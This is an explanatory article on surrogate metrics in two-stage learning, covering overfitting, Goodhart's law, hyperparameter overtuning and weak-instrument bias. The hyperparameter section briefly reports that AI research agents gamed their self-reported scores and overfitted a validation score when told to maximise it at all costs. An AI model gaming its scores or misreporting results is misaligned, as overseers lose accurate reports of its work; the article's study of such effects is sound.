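# Proxy metrics in two-stage learning: when a better first-stage score makes the final result worse

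## Two stages, two measures: the background

Many machine-learning systems have two parts that are trained one after the other. A speech translator may first turn a recording into text and then translate the text. A route finder may first predict how long each road will take and then compute the quickest route. The *second stage* uses the output of the *first stage* to produce the result people want. The *surrogate measure* is the first stage's own score, such as the share of wrong words in the transcript or the error in the predicted travel times. The *primary measure* is the score of the whole pipeline, such as the quality of the translation or the actual journey time.

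A better first stage does not always give a better pipeline, though builders generally assume it does. Speech engineers found exceptions early. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, found that more accurate speech recognition did not always improve understanding of what the speaker meant, even when the component that interpreted the words stayed the same. Understanding depended more on whether the recogniser's language model, which rates how likely word sequences are, suited that goal. He, Deng and Acero (2011), in *Why Word Error Rate Is Not a Good Metric*, raised the same doubt about translation. Word error rate counts surface mistakes but does not account for the role a word plays in its sentence, which often matters for translation.

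### Why builders split the pipeline

For practical reasons, people often don't train everything on the primary measure from the start, even though that is the obvious remedy if one score can improve while the other gets worse.

One reason to split speech translation into two stages is the available data. A system that learns the task in a single step needs recordings paired with translations, and Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) stress in *When End-to-End is Overkill* that these take a lot of work and money to collect. Recordings with transcripts and texts with translations are easier to find. According to the thesis proposal *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023), speech recognition and text translation each typically have larger and more varied collections than direct speech translation.

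Splitting also saves computation. Most current image generators work on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network, an autoencoder, has learned to produce and decode. Dieleman (2025) explains in *Generative modelling in latent space* that most of the information in an image makes no visible difference, so a generator that skips it can be smaller and faster and need less computation. In route finding and similar problems, a two-stage method saves computation because it does not have to solve the optimisation problem again at every step of learning. Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021) point this out in *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* and recommend the two-stage method wherever it does not harm the final result.

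A trained first stage can also serve many second stages. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach and colleagues list this as an advantage of their image generator, because they can train the autoencoder once and reuse it for several generators or for entirely different tasks.

Sometimes the primary measure is hard to train on. Neural networks learn by gradients, which means the training program calculates how a tiny change in each internal weight would change the score, then adjusts the weights in the direction that improves it. A transcript blocks this calculation because it consists of whole words, and a tiny change in a weight either leaves every word as it was or swaps one word for another. The translation score therefore provides no gradient to train on. In other systems the primary measure is human opinion, which is slow and expensive to collect.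 Nathan Lambert, in the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, says this is why researchers who study chatbot training use a learned model in place of human judges.

None of these obstacles rules out *joint training*, which means training the first stage directly on the primary measure, through the second stage. Bahar, Schlueter and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation*, did this by passing the translator the recogniser's probabilities for the possible words instead of a single chosen word, which restored the gradient. Across four tasks, their joint system beat the ordinary two-stage version by up to 1.8 points of BLEU, a score based on overlap with human reference translations.

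### The measures in symbols

Let *f* be a first-stage model. It receives an input *x* and tries to predict *y*, and a loss ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) records how far off it was. The surrogate risk is the average loss over all the cases the model might meet after training:

S(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

Nobody can compute S exactly, because nobody has all those cases. Builders have *n* examples, and from them they compute the empirical version:

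Ŝₙ(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The primary risk P(*f*) is the expected loss of the whole pipeline after the second stage has used *f*. Lower is better for all three quantities.

In the route finder example, following the set-up of Cameron and colleagues, let *c*(*y*, *z*) be the cost of taking route *z* when the true travel times are *y*. The second stage treats the predictions as true and picks the route *z*_f(*x*) that minimises *c*(*f*(*x*), *z*). P is the expected cost of that route under the true travel times, so P(*f*) = E[*c*(*y*, *z*_f(*x*))]. The predictions affect P only through the choice of route. An error that leaves the route unchanged does not raise the traveller's cost, however much it adds to S, but a small error that changes the route can raise it considerably. If the second stage is itself a learned model, P also depends on how easily that model can learn from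 what *f* supplies.

The survey *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (2021) presents the two-stage procedure as a short algorithm. The first step finds the first-stage parameters that minimise a proxy objective. The second step holds those parameters fixed and finds the second-stage parameters that minimise the overall objective, with no feedback to the first step.

The builder wanted a low P but settled for a low S, then could not compute S and settled for a low Ŝₙ. Either of these substitutions can fail without the other failing.

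### Overfitting, held-out data and capacity

The gap between Ŝₙ and S is the familiar one caused by *overfitting*, in which a model learns chance features of its examples along with the pattern. Suppose ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, with some random scatter. A line has two adjustable numbers and will pass near the points. A polynomial with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, with zero training error. But it then fits the scatter, which will differ in new measurements, and between the points it may swing far from any sensible value.

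To detect it, builders keep some examples out of the fitting. The average loss on these *held-out data* is a fair estimate of S, as long as nobody also uses them to choose between models. If somebody does, the estimate tends to be too low for the chosen model.

The ten-number polynomial has more *capacity* than the line, meaning it can fit a wider range of functions. A model's capacity depends on its size, the features it receives, how long it trains, and any penalties on extreme weights. *Capacity control* limits capacity to what the data can support. A builder can choose a smaller model, add a penalty, stop training when the held-out error begins to rise (*early stopping*), or fit several models and keep the one with the lowest held-out error (*validation*).

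Too little capacity also causes errors. If the true relationship is a curve, no straight line will match it, however much data there is. Statisticians call a class of models *well specified* if it contains the true relationship and *misspecified* if it does not.

A standard formula, which Maier, Maier and David (2025) use in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, puts these errors side by side. Let *f** be the best of all possible functions as S measures it, *f*_F the best within the chosen class, *f*ₙ the member of the class with the lowest training error, and *f̂* the model that training actually returns. Then

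S(*f̂*) − S(*f**) = [S(*f̂*) − S(*f*ₙ)] + [S(*f*ₙ) − S(*f*_F)] + [S(*f*_F) − S(*f**)]

The first bracket is the *optimisation error*, which arises because training rarely finds the exact minimum. The middle one is the *estimation error*, which arises from having only *n* examples and includes the effect of overfitting. The last is the *approximation error*, which arises when the class is too narrow. A wider class lowers the approximation error and, in the classical picture, raises the estimation error; capacity control is the search for the best compromise. Maier and colleagues describe all three terms as never negative. The optimisation error can be negative, however, because a model that stops short of the lowest training error can do better on fresh data than one that reaches it, which is why early stopping works.

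The number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to how much capacity the data support. Large neural networks often have enough parameters to fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, describe double descent, in which the error on held-out data falls, rises and then falls again as the training error decreases. Error on held-out data is a more dependable check for models of any size.

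The formula does not include P. With unlimited data and a perfect training algorithm, a builder could reduce all three brackets to zero and obtain *f**, the best possible model by the surrogate measure. Even then, the formula would not measure how good a pipeline *f** makes.

### Three ways for a better score to fail

In *surrogate overfitting*, the surrogate score improves on the data used for fitting or selection but not on fresh data, so Ŝₙ is a poor substitute for S. Capacity control is meant to prevent this.

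In *objective mismatch*, S falls, and fresh data confirm the improvement, but P stays the same or gets worse. The term comes from *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020). It has since spread to related subjects, including the simulated humans that engineers use to train robots (*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, 2026). For example, in a small speech translation experiment, Min and colleagues translated the five transcripts that a recogniser ranked highest for each recording. The top-ranked transcript gave the best translation in only 45.35% of cases. In one recording, the speaker said "distributed ledger", but the top transcript had "distributed lecture", which sounds similar but makes no sense to a translator.

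A two-stage method can fail badly even with unlimited model capacity and training data. Cameron and colleagues prove that this can happen when the first stage predicts averages but the decision depends on how the quantities vary together.

*Exploitation* requires a second stage that searches. S is an average over the cases in the data, so a model can have a low average error and still be badly wrong in a few rare places. A second stage that looks for the best option will tend to find those places, because it favors options that the model overrates. For example, a route finder that takes the minimum over many predicted times will disproportionately choose roads whose travel times are underestimated. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent planning with a learned model of its surroundings may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise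 accurate model makes mistakes.

Some of the model's mistakes may come from overfitting, and limiting its capacity leaves fewer of those for the search to exploit. But the search still runs, and any imperfect model still has errors for it to find.

In principle, a builder can tell these failures apart by measuring the surrogate score in different places. If the score is bad on ordinary fresh data, the first stage has overfitted. If it is good there but bad on the inputs or actions that the second stage picks, the second stage is exploiting errors. If it is good in both places and the pipeline still does badly, the surrogate is measuring the wrong thing. Real systems can have all of these failures at once, so the diagnosis is rarely this simple.

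### An invented example

The numbers below are made up. The three first-stage models are candidates for the same pipeline, and lower is better in every column.

| Model | Surrogate error in training, Ŝₙ | Surrogate error on fresh data, S | Primary loss, P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 15 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 8 |

A builder who looks only at training error picks B, whose error of 4 is far below the others. But B has overfitted, and its error on fresh data is 15, the worst of the three. The pipeline's loss with B is 7, compared with 5 for A.

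A more careful builder holds some data back and compares the models on it. This is capacity control by validation, and it works as intended, rejecting B and picking C, which has the lowest fresh error at 9. But C also has the worst primary loss in the table, 8, compared with the careless builder's 7.

Overfitting cannot explain the step from A to C. C is better than A in training and 3 points better on fresh data, but its primary loss is 3 points higher. The table does not show whether the cause is mismatch or exploitation. To find out, the builder would have to look at what the second stage did with C's predictions. Because the three rows are invented, they do not show how often such an ordering occurs in practice, only that it is possible and that no amount of held-out surrogate data would have revealed it.

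Measuring P for all three models would have shown that A was the best choice. This is often practical even when training on P is not, because it takes three runs of the pipeline and no gradient.

### Goodhart's law

The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about targets in monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms, two of which matter most for two-stage learning.

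In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a candidate that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the other 2 is luck. A higher score still means a better candidate on average. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The goal may even fall as the measure rises, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the strong form of the law. Extremal Goodhart can occur because the relationship really does change at the extremes, or because the model is too simple for the new region. For example, a low-degree polynomial may have fitted well only because the higher terms were small in the data. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute many such cases in machine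 learning to underfitting, so a tighter limit on model capacity can make this failure more likely.

Overfitting is also an example of the law, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe, with Ŝₙ as the measure and S as the goal. *Over-optimisation*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), usually refers instead to the gap between the surrogate and the primary measure. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, optimising the proxy typically makes the true objective "get better, then get worse". An overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on held-out data, on the same task and by the same measure. In over-optimisation, as Lambert notes in the lecture, the proxy score also rises on the validation set, so the usual check for overfitting does not detect it.

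## Choosing hyperparameters by a validation score

Most learning methods have *hyperparameters*, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the strength of a penalty, the learning rate or the list of input features. People usually choose them by training models with different settings and comparing the models' validation scores. They then train the final model with the settings that scored best.

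The hyperparameter search is the first stage, and the final fit is the second. The surrogate measure is the validation error, and the primary measure is the final model's error on new cases. With unlimited validation data, the two measures would agree, apart from a small difference if the final model trains on more examples than the candidates did. The problem here is therefore surrogate overfitting, with almost no objective mismatch.

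It may seem odd that validation, a standard remedy for overfitting, can itself overfit. Guyon, Saffari and colleagues (2010), in *Model Selection*, write the procedure as one minimisation inside another:

θ* = argmin over θ of R₂(*f*_θ), where *f*_θ = the model that minimises R₁ with settings θ

R₁, the training criterion, is used to choose the model's parameters, and R₂, the validation error, is used to choose its hyperparameters. Separating these choices limits capacity. For example, a model that adds up bell-shaped curves centred on the training points can fit any data perfectly if training can also make the curves arbitrarily narrow. If the width is fixed during training, the model's capacity is finite, and a separate search over the width alone can overfit only a little. Guyon and colleagues conclude that the separation reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, because the hyperparameter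 search also fits a finite sample.

### A default and 100 worse alternatives

Suppose a default setting has a true error of 20%, and a builder tries 100 alternatives that each have a true error of 22%. Each validation score is the true error plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, roughly what 400 validation examples would give.

The alternatives score 22% on average, but the builder looks only at the lowest score. The lowest of 100 normal draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest score is about 22 − 2.5 × 2 = 17%. The default scores 20% on average and beats all 100 alternatives only about 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, the builder switches to an alternative and believes the error has fallen to about 17%, when it has risen to 22%.

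| Change to the example | Average score of the best alternative | Chance of leaving the default | Average true error of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 92% | 21.8% |
| 4 times the validation data (noise of 1 point) | 19.5% | 68% | 21.4% |
| 16 times the validation data (noise of 0.5 points) | 20.7% | 9% | 20.2% |
| 10 alternatives instead of 100 | 18.9% | 68% | 21.4% |
| Alternatives' scores shrunk to their average | 22.0% | 16% | 20.3% |

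Noise falls with the square root of the number of validation examples, so halving it takes four times the data. Cutting the candidates from 100 to 10 helps about as much here as quadrupling the data, but in a real search it might also discard a setting that is better than the default.

Shrinkage corrects for the luck in extreme scores (regressional Goodhart) by pulling each score towards the group average. The standard formula keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each score's distance from the average, where τ is the spread of the true errors and σ is the spread of the noise. In the example, all the alternatives are equally good, so τ is zero and every corrected score is 22%. The remaining mistakes come from noise in the default's own score. If the true errors had a spread of 1 point, the fraction would be one fifth, and a score of 17% would become 21%, still worse than the default.

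The example is harsher than most real searches because none of its alternatives is good and the noise in each score is independent. In a real search, models scored on the same validation examples tend to fail on the same hard cases, so much of the noise raises or lowers all the scores together without changing their order.

### Why variance matters as well as bias

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, studied the problem in detail. Let *G*(θ) be the true error with settings θ and *g*(θ) its estimate from a finite sample. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

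E[(*g*(θ) − *G*(θ))²] = (E[*g*(θ)] − *G*(θ))² + Var[*g*(θ)]

The expected squared error of a validation score, as an estimate of the true error, is its squared bias plus its variance. Selection only needs the score to be lowest near the settings where the true error is lowest, so the score doesn't have to be unbiased, although researchers often recommend scores for that reason. If every score is 3 points too high, the same candidate still has the lowest score. Variance does more harm because it changes which settings score lowest from one sample to the next. A biased score with low variance can therefore select better settings than an unbiased score with high variance.

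Cawley and Talbot tested this on an artificial two-class problem where the best achievable error is about 12.38%. Their classifier had a separate adjustable scale for each input feature. With 4,096 training points and scales tuned on the true error, it reached 12.50%, so the model was capable of near-optimal performance. They then generated 1,000 data sets of only 64 points and tuned the classifier on each by four-fold cross-validation, in which each quarter of the data tests a model trained on the other three. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose. Both were squared errors, so the rise cannot be explained by a difference in measures.

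A second experiment used a fixed training set and varied only the validation set. With 64 validation examples, the selected models ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. Noise in the selection score can favour a model that is too simple, so overfitting the score doesn't always produce one that is too flexible. With 256 examples, the selected settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

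A further experiment compared the flexible classifier with a simpler version, which had one scale for all features, on thirteen standard data sets. The flexible version contains the simple one as a special case, so with ideal settings it could not do worse. On eight of the thirteen, it had a better average selection score but a higher test error. On the data set called "heart", which had 170 training examples, the flexible version improved the selection score from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. On "image", with 1,300 training examples, the flexible version was better on both. The selection score was a squared error and the test score was the share of wrong answers, so some of the disagreement may come from the mismatch between the two measures. But the artificial problem shows that noise alone can produce the same pattern.

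### Langford's "brittle" measures

Some scores are riskier to select on than others. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a 2005 blog post by the machine-learning researcher John Langford, lists common ways to overstate a system's performance. One is to use a "brittle" measure, such as entropy, mutual information or leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each example after training it on all the others.

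When a reader asked what "brittle" meant, Langford replied with a thought experiment about a sealed box that takes inputs and returns the probability of a label. If the score is the share of wrong answers, a test on *m* independent examples gives a bound on the box's true error that holds with high probability, whatever distribution the examples come from. No such guarantee exists for a loss without an upper limit. Log loss, on which entropy and mutual information depend, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the box gave to the outcome that occurred. If the box gives probability zero to something that happens once in 10,000 cases, its expected log loss is infinite. But a test on 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing the event, and the score may then look excellent.

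Another commenter objected that mutual information has an upper bound and that mixing every prediction with a uniform guess would cap log loss. Langford answered that, with mixing, the box can score better by reporting something other than its true probabilities. Cutting off only the extreme values avoids most of that problem, but estimates of a capped log loss still usually converge more slowly than estimates of the error rate, because the loss covers a wider range.

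Langford also noted that for some combinations of learner and problem, the leave-one-out estimate varies as much as a single coin flip, however many examples there are. Suppose the labels are random zeros and ones, and the learner always predicts 1 if its training labels contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Its true error is 50%. In leave-one-out testing, it gets every example right if the full set has an even number of ones and every example wrong if the number is odd. The estimate is therefore 0% or 100%, with equal probability.

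No sensible person would use that learner. In *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, Kearns and Ron (1997) offered modest reassurance by proving bounds under which the leave-one-out estimate is, at worst, not much less accurate than the training error. Guyon and colleagues advise against using leave-one-out for selection because of its high variance, except where it saves a lot of computation. Langford also saw people combine leave-one-out with feature selection and quickly overfit severely.

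### How often tuning backfires

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how common overtuning is. The *incumbent* is the setting with the best validation score so far in a search. *Overtuning* is the current incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far. To compare tasks, they divide this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent made over the starting setting.

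Suppose the starting setting has a test error of 20%, a later incumbent reaches 16%, and the search ends on one with 17%. The overtuning is 1 point, and the relative overtuning is 1/4. If the search instead ends at 21%, the relative overtuning is 5/4, and the builder would have done better to keep the starting setting. Schneider and colleagues call relative overtuning above 1 severe.

They distinguish overtuning from the plain gap between validation and test error, which does no harm if the winner is still the best choice.

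A reanalysis of seven public collections of tuning runs found that about 60% of the runs had no overtuning and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning that the run ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning.

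These percentages exclude about 38.5% of runs. The relative measure is unreliable when tuning barely improves the test score, so Schneider and colleagues counted only runs in which the test score improved by at least 0.001 at some point. The example of the 100 alternatives would be excluded, because no incumbent in it ever beats the default. The share of all tuning runs that end worse than they began could therefore be higher or lower than 10%.

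In an analysis of 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each, longer searches overtuned more, though the effect levelled off. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 nearly halved the odds of overtuning. Flexible learners were more likely to overtune than a penalised linear model, with odds about five times as high for CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees.

Log loss did better in these runs than Langford's warning might suggest. Compared with accuracy, it slightly raised the odds of some overtuning but made the overtuning much smaller when it occurred. The two findings are compatible because Langford asked what a score can guarantee about an arbitrary black box, while Schneider and colleagues observed ordinary learners on ordinary data, where disastrous predictions are uncommon. Langford's argument also leaves out an advantage of log loss, which is that it responds to small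 changes in confidence, whereas accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold.

Other recent experiments found mild effects. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately chose settings by their test scores. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with 30 candidate settings per search. Tuning on the test set inflated the results significantly on every benchmark. But on the two image-style benchmarks, tuning on validation data and tuning on test data led to equally good settings in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always the same setting. The average inflation was usually smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and the ranking of the models barely changed. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also reports that validation and test results improved together over its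 searches.

Automated research agents may be more prone to overfitting a validation score, because they can try many more ideas than a person. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on machine-learning competitions in which choosing an agent's final entry by test score instead of validation score raised its medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Better selection could gain at most that much, since choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test set. Some of the gap also came from agents gaming their self-reported scores.

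### Controlling the capacity of the search

The remedies for overfitting in training also work on the hyperparameter search. *Preventing Over-Fitting during Model Selection via Bayesian Regularisation of the Hyper-Parameters* (Cawley and Talbot, 2007) added a penalty to the selection score that discouraged large values of the scale settings and so favoured smoother models. This helped in some cases. *Kernel Learning at the First Level of Inference* (Cawley and Talbot, 2014) still described the problem as "far from solved". Its new method fitted the feature scales during training, with a penalty, leaving only two penalty strengths to choose by validation. This did significantly better than the conventional approach and improved on the 2007 method.

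Reducing the noise in the scores is simpler. In the analysis by Schneider and colleagues, five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds of overtuning by almost 40% compared with a single validation split, but took much more computation. Stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it can end a search before it reaches a very good setting. Reserving a separate data set for the final choice can also make the result worse, because it leaves less data for everything else.

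*Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data* (Ng, 1997) showed that when there are many candidates and their validation scores are noisy, picking one with a higher validation error can give a better result than picking the one with the lowest. Ng's algorithm estimates which candidate in the ranking to pick. According to Schneider and colleagues, it works well with noisy data but is too cautious when there is little noise.

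Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a formula for the capacity of the search itself. Suppose the outcome of a search must be one of *M* possible descriptions, fixed in advance, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation error of every possible outcome is within

√( ln(2*M*/δ) / 2*n* )

of its true error, where *n* is the number of validation examples. *M* appears inside a logarithm, so even a very large search is safe if there are enough examples. They tested the idea on AI research agents. After one agent had searched with the help of validation scores, a fresh agent received only the training data and a description of the winning strategy at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text) long. It largely matched the first agent's performance, which suggests that the winning strategy contained little information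 about quirks of the validation set.

In another experiment, agents searched with only one bit of feedback per attempt, indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the formula puts the final score within about 4.7 points of the true value, with 95% confidence. The agents did at least as well as they did with full numerical scores. When agents instead had access to the validation data and instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce the advantage.

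In this case, capacity control addresses the whole problem if the builder applies it to the search as well as to the model. More validation data bring the surrogate closer to the primary measure, and a smaller search is less likely to select hyperparameters that scored well by chance. Some risk remains with finite data, including for builders who tune a first stage's capacity on the primary measure.

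### Nested validation

The winning validation score is too optimistic to use as an estimate of the chosen setting's error. *Nested validation* gives a better estimate by repeating the whole search inside each test. The builder divides the data into, say, ten parts and sets one aside. The builder then chooses features and settings by an inner round of validation on the other nine parts, trains a final model on those nine, and tests it on the part set aside. The builder repeats this for each of the ten parts and averages the results. The average estimates the error of the entire procedure, including any error added by choosing bad settings. Estimators of causal effects use a related way of separating data, called sample splitting.

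A common shortcut is to tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then cross-validate with those settings fixed. Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared this shortcut with nested validation and found that it gave a lower error on all thirteen data sets, even with only two hyperparameters to tune. On the breast cancer data, the error was 26.3% with the shortcut and 27.5% with nested validation. The gap was often as large as the typical difference between competing learning methods.

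Another popular shortcut was to tune hyperparameters on only the first five of many random splits of the data and use the median settings for every split. Under nested validation, three classifiers did not differ significantly in accuracy. When Cawley and Talbot assessed one classifier with the median shortcut and the other two with nested validation, the first appeared significantly better than both. The shortcut favoured methods most when their selection scores were noisiest, so a comparison could give the wrong ranking even if it used the shortcut for every method.

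## Prediction as a first step in estimating causal effects

Suppose researchers want to know whether a cholesterol drug prevents heart attacks, and they have only the records of 2,000 patients. Half the patients are at high risk. In that group, 20% have a heart attack without the drug and 15% with it. In the low-risk group, the figures are 4% and 3%, so the drug cuts the risk by a quarter in both groups. But doctors gave it to 800 of the 1,000 high-risk patients and only 200 of the 1,000 low-risk patients. Of the 1,000 patients who took the drug, 126 had a heart attack, compared with 72 of the 1,000 who did not, so a simple comparison makes the drug look dangerous.

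The drug is the *treatment*, the heart attack is the *outcome*, and the patient's prior risk is a *confounder*, meaning it affects both. With a single confounder, the researchers can compare patients within each risk group, but when there are dozens, hardly any two patients match on all of them. Researchers then often start by building a model that predicts the treatment or the outcome, and use its predictions in a second stage to estimate the treatment's effect.

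The surrogate measure is the accuracy of those predictions. The primary measure is the expected squared error of the estimated effect, which equals the estimate's squared bias plus its variance, as it does for a validation score.

Researchers can't compute this error on real data because they don't know the true effect. Someone building route finders can try several on real roads and keep the best, but a researcher estimating an effect has no such test. Most of the evidence therefore comes from mathematics and from simulations in which researchers set the true effect themselves.

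### Why more instruments bring back the bias

Sometimes the records lack an important confounder. People with more schooling earn more, but some of the difference may come from ability, which census data do not contain. One solution is to find an *instrument*, something that changes how much schooling people get but has no other connection with their earnings.

In 1991, the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used season of birth. American children usually started school in the calendar year they turned six and could leave at a fixed age, often 16. Those born in January were older when they started, so they reached the leaving age with less schooling. Men born in the first quarter of the year averaged about 0.1 fewer years of schooling than other men.

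The usual method is *two-stage least squares*. The first stage predicts each person's schooling from the instruments by ordinary linear regression. The second stage regresses earnings on predicted schooling. In symbols, with schooling *x*, earnings *y* and instruments *z*,

*x* = *z*′π + *v*  and  *y* = β*x* + *u*

The aim is to estimate β, the effect of schooling. Ability affects both *v* and *u*, which makes them correlated and biases an ordinary regression of *y* on *x*. If the first stage recovered *z*′π exactly, the predictions would contain none of *v*, and the bias would disappear.

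But the first stage has to estimate π from *n* people. Each instrument, even a useless one, lets the regression fit on average 1/*n* of the variance of *v* by chance. With *K* instruments, the predictions therefore contain about *K*/*n* of it. Write σ²_z for the variance of *z*′π, σ²_v for the variance of *v*, and σ_uv for the covariance of *u* and *v*. The bias is then roughly

(*K*/*n*) σ_uv / (σ²_z + (*K*/*n*) σ²_v)

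When *K* = *n*, this equals σ_uv / (σ²_z + σ²_v), the bias of the ordinary regression. The match is exact because a linear regression with as many instruments as observations fits every person's schooling perfectly, so the predicted schooling is the actual schooling and the second stage is the ordinary regression.

An invented example has 1,000 people, σ²_z = 0.1, σ²_v = 1 and σ_uv = 0.5. Only five instruments are informative, and the researcher keeps adding useless ones.

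| Instruments | Variance of schooling explained in the sample | Approximate bias of the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 18% | 0.25 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.45 (same as ordinary regression) |

The improvement in fit is surrogate overfitting, which would show up on held-out data. With 100 instruments, the first stage would predict new people's schooling slightly worse than a plain average would.

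### Birth dates drawn at random

Bound, Jaeger and Baker (1995), in *Problems with Instrumental Variables Estimation*, showed that this can happen even in a very large sample by reanalysing Angrist and Krueger's census data on 329,509 men. An ordinary regression put the return to a year of schooling at 0.063, or about 6% higher weekly earnings. With indicators for three of the four birth quarters as instruments, the two-stage estimate was 0.142, with a standard error of 0.033. Angrist and Krueger had also let the effect of birth quarter differ by year and state of birth, which gave up to 180 instruments and much smaller standard errors.

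At Krueger's suggestion, Bound and colleagues then replaced each man's real quarter of birth with a random one and repeated the analysis 500 times. The random quarters contained no information about schooling, so the analysis should have produced no estimate.

| Instruments | First-stage F | Estimate with real quarters (standard error) | Mean estimate with random quarters (mean standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
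| 30 | 4.7 | 0.081 (0.016) | 0.062 (0.037) |
| 28, with extra age controls | 1.6 | 0.060 (0.029) | 0.061 (0.039) |
| 180 | 2.4 | 0.083 (0.009) | 0.060 (0.015) |
| 178, with extra age controls | 1.9 | 0.081 (0.011) | 0.060 (0.015) |

The random instruments produced the same estimate as ordinary regression, and in the larger models the standard errors were small enough to make it look like a real finding. The problem was visible in the first-stage F statistic but not in the second-stage results. The F statistic compares the variance explained per instrument with the amount expected by chance, and it stayed near 1 for the random quarters.

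The large sample gave little protection because the real instruments were so weak. The 180 instruments explained about 0.13% of the variance in schooling, and 180 random variables would explain about 0.055% by chance, so about two fifths of the fit was noise. This agrees with the rule Bound and colleagues give, that the two-stage bias is about 1/F of the ordinary regression's bias.

*Leniency Designs* (2025) refines the rule for studies that use the varying strictness of judges or other examiners as an instrument. The remaining bias is the ordinary bias divided by the product of (1 − R²) and the expected F, where R² is the share of variance that the instruments really explain. In the invented example with 100 instruments, F is about 2 and R² about 0.09, so 55% of the ordinary bias remains, as in the table. If the expected F is below 10, more than a tenth of the ordinary bias remains. Studies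 with many examiners often have a low F even when strictness matters considerably, because the formula for F divides by the number of instruments.

Angrist and Krueger's estimate may still have been close to correct. With a single instrument, for birth in the fourth quarter, the two-stage estimate is 0.074 and the matching ordinary regression gives 0.071. Angrist and a later co-author, Brigham Frandsen, take this similarity as a sign that the ordinary regression is about right in these data. If so, bias towards it caused little error, but the many-instrument analysis could not have shown that.

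Bound and colleagues also raised a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Families of children born in winter had slightly lower incomes, and sons' incomes tend to follow their parents'. That alone would be expected to lower the earnings of men born in the first quarter by about 0.95%, and the actual gap was 1.1%. When an instrument barely affects schooling, even a weak direct link with earnings can badly bias the estimate, however well the first stage is fitted.

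### Predicting from other people's data

The overfitting is harmful because both stages use data from the same people. Angrist and Krueger (1995), in *Split Sample Instrumental Variables*, proposed dividing the sample in half at random. The researcher estimates the first-stage coefficients in one half, then uses them to predict schooling in the other half and runs the second stage there. The coefficients still contain noise, but that noise comes from different people, so it is unrelated to *u* in the second half.

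This changes the direction of the bias. Noise in the predictions now spreads them out without any matching change in earnings, so the estimated slope shrinks towards zero. In the invented example with 100 instruments, it would shrink to roughly 30% of its true value. This error is safer than a bias towards the confounded answer for a researcher who wants to know whether an effect exists. It is also easy to correct. The researcher can estimate the shrinkage factor from the second half of the data and divide the slope by it. The bias then vanishes as the number of instruments grows, provided the number of observations per instrument stays fixed.

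Halving the sample wastes data. Angrist, Imbens and Krueger (1995), in *Jackknife Instrumental Variables Estimation*, instead predicted each person's schooling from a first stage fitted to everyone else's data.

The choice of estimator still changes conclusions. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) gives an example where the outcome is time spent incarcerated and interaction terms multiply the number of instruments. Two-stage least squares estimates an increase of about 130 days. Two recent jackknife estimators give increases of 51 to 56 days, neither of which is statistically different from zero.

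### Letting validation choose the instruments

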